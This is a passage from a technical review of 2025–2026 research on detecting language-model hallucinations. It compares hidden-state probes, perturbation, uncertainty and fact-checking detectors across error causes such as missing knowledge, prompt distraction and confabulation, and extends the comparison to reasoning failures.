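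A single recall signal could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose the probe treats signs of recall as signs of a correct answer. Blocking the question removes those signs, so verdicts of "correct" flip to "wrong" and verdicts of "wrong" don't change. The cases that flip would be mostly correct answers about popular subjects, which is what Luo and colleagues found. A single signal is less able to explain the gain from separate probes, which suggests that training for different kinds of case helps even if the two pathways are not distinct.

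In another, more relevant experiment, they kept correct answers but replaced the subject of each question with one from another question, which made the answers false. Question-anchored verdicts often flipped, far more than when random words were replaced. The hidden state at the answer therefore reflects whether the answer fits the subject. But a randomly chosen subject usually has no association with the old answer, so the probe could be responding to the missing association rather than the falsehood. Using a subject with a strong but false link to the answer would separate the two explanations. For example, the question could ask for Obama's birthplace when the answer given is Chicago.

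## Detectors compared by cause of error, 2026

In 2026, two papers each sorted wrong answers by cause and ran a range of detectors on the same answers. Tong and colleagues proposed four causes and built a new detector for one of them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* divided errors by whether any rewording of the question gets the right answer.

### Competing associations

In an example from Tong and colleagues, a question asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician with links to Warner Bros. Records but not to the act All-Stars. Both men had links to the label, but Clapton also had links to the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chooses Clapton, possibly because its training text ties Warner Bros. Records much more closely to him and this association outweighs the All-Stars condition.

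They describe the competition with a ratio:

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ (π_r / π_w) × (q_r / q_w)

Here π_r and π_w are how common the right and wrong associations were in training, and q_r and q_w are how strongly the words of the question go with each. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the wrong association was three times as common, and the words favour the right one by two to one, then the ratio is 2/3 and the model answers correctly 40% of the time. The formula assumes that the model holds both facts, so it describes only errors made despite knowledge.

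Most of the tests used ScientistQA, a question set from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). For each question, the model has to decide which of two scientists fits a description. Tong and colleagues selected 91 errors where one phrase in the question favoured the right scientist and another the wrong one, then sampled ten answers to each question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the right scientist in 37.9% of the samples. Blanking out the phrase that favoured the wrong scientist raised this to 52.4%, while blanking out a random phrase of the same length left it at 38.0%. Blanking out the phrase that favoured the right scientist lowered it to 15.4%.

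They also further trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The more often a fact appeared with one person, the more the models favoured that person when a question mentioned the fact, even if it was true of both candidates.

### The two-stage detector

The detector needs the model's answer and an alternative. It measures the model's preference as the average log-probability per token of the model's answer minus that of the alternative. It then blanks out each two-word stretch of the prompt in turn and records how the preference changes. In the second stage, it deletes the most influential stretch and repeats the scan on the remaining prompt.

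For one question, the right answer was Stephen Hawking, but the model preferred Peter Higgs by 0.67. Without the phrase "received an honorary doctorate", it preferred Hawking by 0.33. In another case, the model correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, and removing the most influential phrase left the two candidates almost tied. Tong and colleagues expect that, in general, removing the misleading phrase behind an error will uncover the right association, while removing the evidence behind a correct answer will leave the model undecided.

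A trained logistic regression turns these measurements into a score. The table compares the AUROC of this detector with that of others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The known subset of ScientistQA contains questions for which a separate test had shown that the model knew the facts that decide the answer.

| Detector | ScientistQA, known subset | ScientistQA, full | TriviaQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) | DROP (questions on a passage) |
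|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell's network) | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement with other samples) | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |

The Perturbation detector has a large lead on ScientistQA, but not all of it comes from perturbation. Of the detector's 127 inputs, 80 come from hidden states, including states for the alternative answer. With Llama on the known subset, hidden states alone, without perturbation, scored 0.894, and adding the changes that perturbation causes raised this to 0.910. The gain was similar with Mistral (0.807 to 0.825) and larger with Qwen (0.762 to 0.853). Much of the lead over SAPLMA with Llama therefore seems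 to come from using hidden states for both candidate answers and from summarising them differently.

Seeing the alternative answer also makes the detector's task easier. On TriviaQA, the two candidates are always the reference answer and a prepared distractor, so one is right. A detector in ordinary use would have no such pair. When Tong and colleagues withheld the alternative, in a run on slightly different sets of questions, the AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.896 on TriviaQA and from 0.902 to 0.866 on the known subset.

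The ordinary probe's low score is partly due to a strict test. ScientistQA has several questions about the same person, and the main experiment puts all of a person's questions in either the training data or the test data. When the team split the questions at random instead, the probe's AUROC on the known subset rose from 0.73–0.77 to 0.90, while perturbation gained about 0.01. With the random split, the probe had evidently learned a good deal about particular people, which strengthens the earlier concern about overlapping questions in *HACK*.

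### Four causes and a failed prediction

Tong and colleagues sort errors using two measurements. The first is a closed-book test that estimates how strongly the model prefers the right fact to the wrong one when nothing else in the prompt interferes. The second comes from having the model answer the original question six more times. The rules in the table apply to ScientistQA and TriviaQA. For the other two datasets, the team replaced the closed-book test with six attempts at a simplified version of the problem.

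| Cause | Rule | ScientistQA, full | ScientistQA, known | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | prefers the right fact with probability 25–75% | 43% | 15% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Wrong knowledge | below 25% | 5% | 0% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Distraction by the prompt | above 75%, and wrong at least 5 times in 6 | 35% | 57% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable inference | above 75%, and wrong 2 to 4 times in 6 | 15% | 26% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

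The first two causes roughly match HK− errors, and the last two roughly match HK+ errors. The known subset still has some errors from missing knowledge because the team selected it earlier, using a different rule.

Perturbation is predicted to work best on errors caused by distraction, and outside evidence on errors caused by wrong knowledge. Probes and measures of uncertainty should work best on errors caused by missing knowledge or unstable inference, where the model's answers and internal states vary more.

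Contrary to the last prediction, three of four detectors do worse on the full version of ScientistQA than on its known subset. The prediction implies better scores for probes and uncertainty measures on the full set, because missing knowledge and unstable inference together account for 58% of errors there, compared with 41% in the known subset. Missing knowledge alone rises from 15% to 43%, while unstable inference becomes less common. From the known subset to the full set, SAPLMA falls from 0.671 to 0.657, SelfCheckGPT from 0.593 to 0.580 and the middle-layer probe from 0.730 to 0.646. Semantic entropy gains 0.010 but stays close to chance.

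Comparisons between datasets do not support the prediction either. The two causes account for 41% of errors on GSM8K, a smaller share than on the full ScientistQA, yet SelfCheckGPT scores 0.790 on GSM8K and 0.580 on ScientistQA. Perturbation scores best on TriviaQA, where it should be weakest because 85% of errors come from missing or wrong knowledge. Question format seems to affect the scores more than the mix of causes does.

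Lucky guesses are one possible explanation. A model that has to choose between two scientists without knowing the deciding fact will be right about half the time. Its right and wrong guesses arise in the same way, so a detector cannot use signs of ignorance to tell them apart. The full set of about 2,900 questions has 1,334 classified errors and roughly 1,560 correct answers. If there is one lucky guess for each of the 573 errors from missing knowledge, then guesses make up 43% of the errors and 37% of the correct answers. A detector that recognised every guess, and nothing else, would have an AUROC of only 0.53.

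Models are much less likely to guess correctly on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. A model that guesses the name of an obscure person's father will almost always be wrong, so a sign of ignorance is also a sign of error. Simhi and colleagues' six-answer test also excludes most lucky guesses, because its correct answers come only from questions the model knows. High scores on errors from ignorance may therefore depend on a test set in which ignorance hardly ever produces a right answer, a condition that multiple-choice questions don't meet.

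A fact-checking model with access to outside evidence, in this case both scientists' full profiles, compared how well the profiles supported each candidate. It scored 0.926 on the known subset and 0.987 on the full set.

### Combining detectors

If detectors catch different kinds of error, combining them should help most where the errors are mixed. On GSM8K, Tong and colleagues trained a second classifier on the scores of two detectors. With Llama, perturbation alone scored 0.732, SelfCheckGPT alone scored 0.783, and the combination scored 0.821. The combined score was the same for Mistral and Qwen.

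Adding a hidden-state probe to perturbation helped less, raising the best single score by 0.004 to 0.014 depending on the model. On TriviaQA, feeding both sets of features to one network did slightly worse than perturbation alone with Llama and Mistral, and clearly worse with Qwen (0.866 against 0.902). Combining perturbation with SelfCheckGPT did not help on ScientistQA, although its errors also have mixed causes. The team did not report separate scores for each cause, so it is unclear whether the gain on GSM8K came from covering more causes or from averaging two imperfect scores.

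### What the transfer tests change

Tong and colleagues also trained detectors on ScientistQA and applied them unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. With Llama, perturbation had an AUROC of 0.931 on the new subjects. The main detector had trained on the known subset of ScientistQA, and the test set contained only questions for which the model knew the facts about both candidates. The errors in both sets were therefore mostly made despite knowledge, so the high AUROC is not evidence about whether detectors transfer between causes of error.

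An appendix examines transfer more directly by repeating the test with detectors trained on the full ScientistQA, which adds many errors from ignorance to the training data. The 849 test questions stay the same.

| Detector | Trained on the known subset | Trained on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.677 | 0.598 |
| SAPLMA | 0.606 | 0.610 |

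The middle-layer probe scored 0.08 lower when its training data included errors from ignorance, even though the full set has more than twice as many questions. This drop would be expected if the two kinds of error pull a probe in different directions. However, the score of SAPLMA, which also uses hidden states, did not change. The test set has only 163 errors, so chance alone could shift a single score by about 0.025. The full set also includes lucky guesses labelled as correct, which could impair a probe whatever the geometry of the errors. A probe trained only on errors from ignorance would have been more informative, but the team did not train one.

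Another test changes the mix of causes more sharply. The team trained the perturbation detector on TriviaQA, where most errors come from missing or wrong knowledge, and applied it to DROP, where most come from distraction. With Llama it scored 0.709, compared with 0.919 for a detector trained on DROP. The figures were 0.852 and 0.968 for Mistral, and 0.705 and 0.907 for Qwen. These are large losses, but the task also changed from trivia to reading comprehension, and the alternative answers changed too. One of the two TriviaQA candidates is always right, but a language model wrote the alternative for DROP, so both candidates there can be wrong.

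### Semantic illusions, confabulations and expressed uncertainty

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* sorts errors by behaviour alone. The team put each question to a model in several wordings that add no hints, under different instructions and sampling settings. If the model gets the original question wrong but answers correctly under any of these conditions, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which many people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah. If the model is never right and never voices doubt, the error is a confabulation. If it is never right but voices doubt at least once, the paper labels the error expressed uncertainty and does not count it as hallucination.

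The labels stabilize after about ten wordings, when their agreement with the labels from all thirty reaches a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Semantic illusions are a much looser category than HK+ errors. Gemma 3 12B answered the median illusion correctly under only 17% of the wordings, and Llama 3.1 8B under 13%. A model with a 13% chance of being right on each independent attempt would have a 43% chance of failing all six attempts in Simhi and colleagues' test, which would make the error HK−. It would have almost no chance of passing all six, and the test would discard the question in the remaining cases. Repeated answers to a single wording are less independent than this calculation assumes, but many semantic illusions probably involve half-known facts or occasional lucky guesses.

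### Fourteen methods on three labels

The team applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations to the two models, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions. They labelled the errors twice, first using only instructions to give an answer, then adding an instruction that invited the model to admit when it did not know. The team gave the methods only the original question. The table gives averages for the seven detectors that rely on a measure of uncertainty. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that a detector fails to flag.

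| Labelling | Label | Share of errors | Mean hallucination score | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation | Semantic illusion | 62% | 0.43 | 35.6% |
| | Confabulation | 36% | 0.54 | 34.2% |
| | Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 0.61 | 22.9% |
| With the invitation | Semantic illusion | 64% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| | Confabulation | 4% | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| | Expressed uncertainty | 32% | 0.57 | 30.8% |

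*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls confabulations a blind spot. The detectors missed half of them under the second scheme. Under the first, detection across all methods was about 6% lower for confabulations than for illusions.

Detectors that rely on doubt expressed in words were best at flagging expressed uncertainty and worst at flagging confabulations. Detectors that use the model's internal states caught confabulations more often than illusions, regardless of how many wordings the team used for the labels.

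Confabulations were also much harder to correct. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the illusions they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, as it did for HK+ errors. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

### Are errors from ignorance easy or hard to detect?

These results seem to conflict with those of Cheang and colleagues, whose probes detected unassociated hallucinations, the errors least tied to the subject, far better than associated ones. Confabulations should include many unassociated hallucinations, because a model with no knowledge of a subject will answer incorrectly however the question is worded.

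Much of the difference comes from the rule that a single admission of doubt, under any condition, removes a question from the confabulations. When the team invited such admissions, confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The model rarely voiced doubt without the invitation, so it must still give confident wrong answers to most of the relabelled questions under ordinary instructions. For a study of knowledge, these are also errors from ignorance.

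Recombining the two groups, weighted by their shares, tests this explanation. Under the first scheme, detectors missed 33.6% of the errors that no wording corrects, and under the second they missed 33.0%. The invitation therefore barely changed how often detectors missed these errors overall. It moved the easier ones to another label, and detectors missed half of the few that remained. They missed semantic illusions slightly more often than the combined group, at about 36%. The hallucination scores differ more clearly, averaging about 0.55 for the combined group and 0.42 to 0.43 for illusions.

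The difference in these data is in the same direction as the one Cheang and colleagues reported, but much smaller. The calculation uses averages over detectors whose miss rates vary widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. Miss rates also ignore false alarms, so they can be compared between kinds of error but not with an AUROC.

Like Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, the errors that remain after filtering are harder to detect and may come from a misconception or a strong false association. One example could be the claim that Roy Keane was Manchester United's longest-serving captain. Errors from ignorance therefore range from easily detected blind guesses to confident false beliefs that are hard to detect.

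### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a probe on HK− errors alone and tested it on HK+ errors, or the reverse, with the same correct answers for comparison. However, in a survey reported in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 19 of 24 lead authors of papers on hallucination named the availability of knowledge as one of the most important ways to categorise errors.

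In the published transfer tests, Simhi and colleagues moved probes only between prompts that cause errors made despite knowledge (HK+), and Cheang and colleagues tested transfer only through refusal training. Neither group tested whether a detector transfers between HK+ errors and errors from ignorance.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) has the closest design. It trains a probe on four of five error types and tests it on the fifth, holding out each type in turn. The AUROC was above 0.91 on every held-out type. But types such as off-by-one mistakes, wrong units and wrong orders of magnitude describe what an error looks like, not why a model made it. The errors were also made by corrupting otherwise clean solutions, so the result resembles the good scores that probes reach on edited text. The paper does show that the same design would work for causes, which would require only the six-answer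 labels and a fixed set of correct answers.

### Larger models

The mix of causes shifts as models improve. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a model labelled "Claude-low" correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding facts for 76% of ScientistQA items. It still chose the wrong scientist for 19% of those items, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. At most 5.5% of its errors came from knowing neither fact. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about a third of the errors that Tong and colleagues classified were in the known subset. The two papers may have used different prompts, but the gap between their results fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that failed recall accounts for a larger share of errors in larger models.

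If this holds in general, a detector that works mainly on errors from ignorance will become less useful as models grow. But the Claude results cover only behaviour and don't show how well a probe would do.

Studies of detectors on larger open models, such as *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, do not separate errors by cause. *PARALLAX* (2026) instead checks high scores on Llama-3.3-70B by comparing each detector with a classifier that sees only the text, as Seo and colleagues do. It treats a lead of less than 0.05 as a warning that the detector may add nothing.

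### Reasoning models

When a model reasons at length, a wrong answer can come from a lack of ability or from one bad step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated these cases in two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. They cut each wrong solution at many points, had the model continue from each point several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. They classed a point as lost if the success rate was 10% or lower at that point and every later one.

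The failures fall into three kinds. In a capability gap, the model could not reach the right answer even from the start. In a near miss, it could still have reached the right answer at every point tested. In the third kind, the model could reach the right answer until a single mistaken step, such as a sign error. Capability gaps are the nearest equivalent of HK− errors, although a model may lack a skill rather than a fact. The other two are closer to HK+ errors.

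A probe trained on all the solutions, labelled only as right or wrong, had an AUROC of 0.81 with both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77.

The probe's average hid large differences between types of error. In the larger model, with a cut-off of 0.5, it missed 81% of fatal-step errors and 47% of near misses. Its miss rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of its rate for fatal-step errors. Adjusting for solution length, problem difficulty and two other factors narrowed the difference between fatal-step errors and near misses to 12.5 points. In the smaller model, the adjusted difference was 3.7 points.

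Here the probe did worst on the failures closest to ignorance and on one of the other two kinds. Near misses may be easier to detect because the model could still reach either a right or a wrong answer until the end, and its hidden state may reflect that. In the other two kinds, the model has almost no chance of recovering by the time it finishes, and it may look as settled as it does after a correct solution. If so, detection depends more on how firmly the model has committed to an answer, as with self-consistent errors, than on whether it could have found the right one.

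The ranking changed when Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on hidden states from the same layers, using the success rates of the continuations as labels for wrong solutions. The first probe scored a random fatal-step error as more likely to be correct than a random near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. The probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause. Even so, the hidden states support either ranking, so a detector's blind spot can come from its training as well as from what the model's activations contain.
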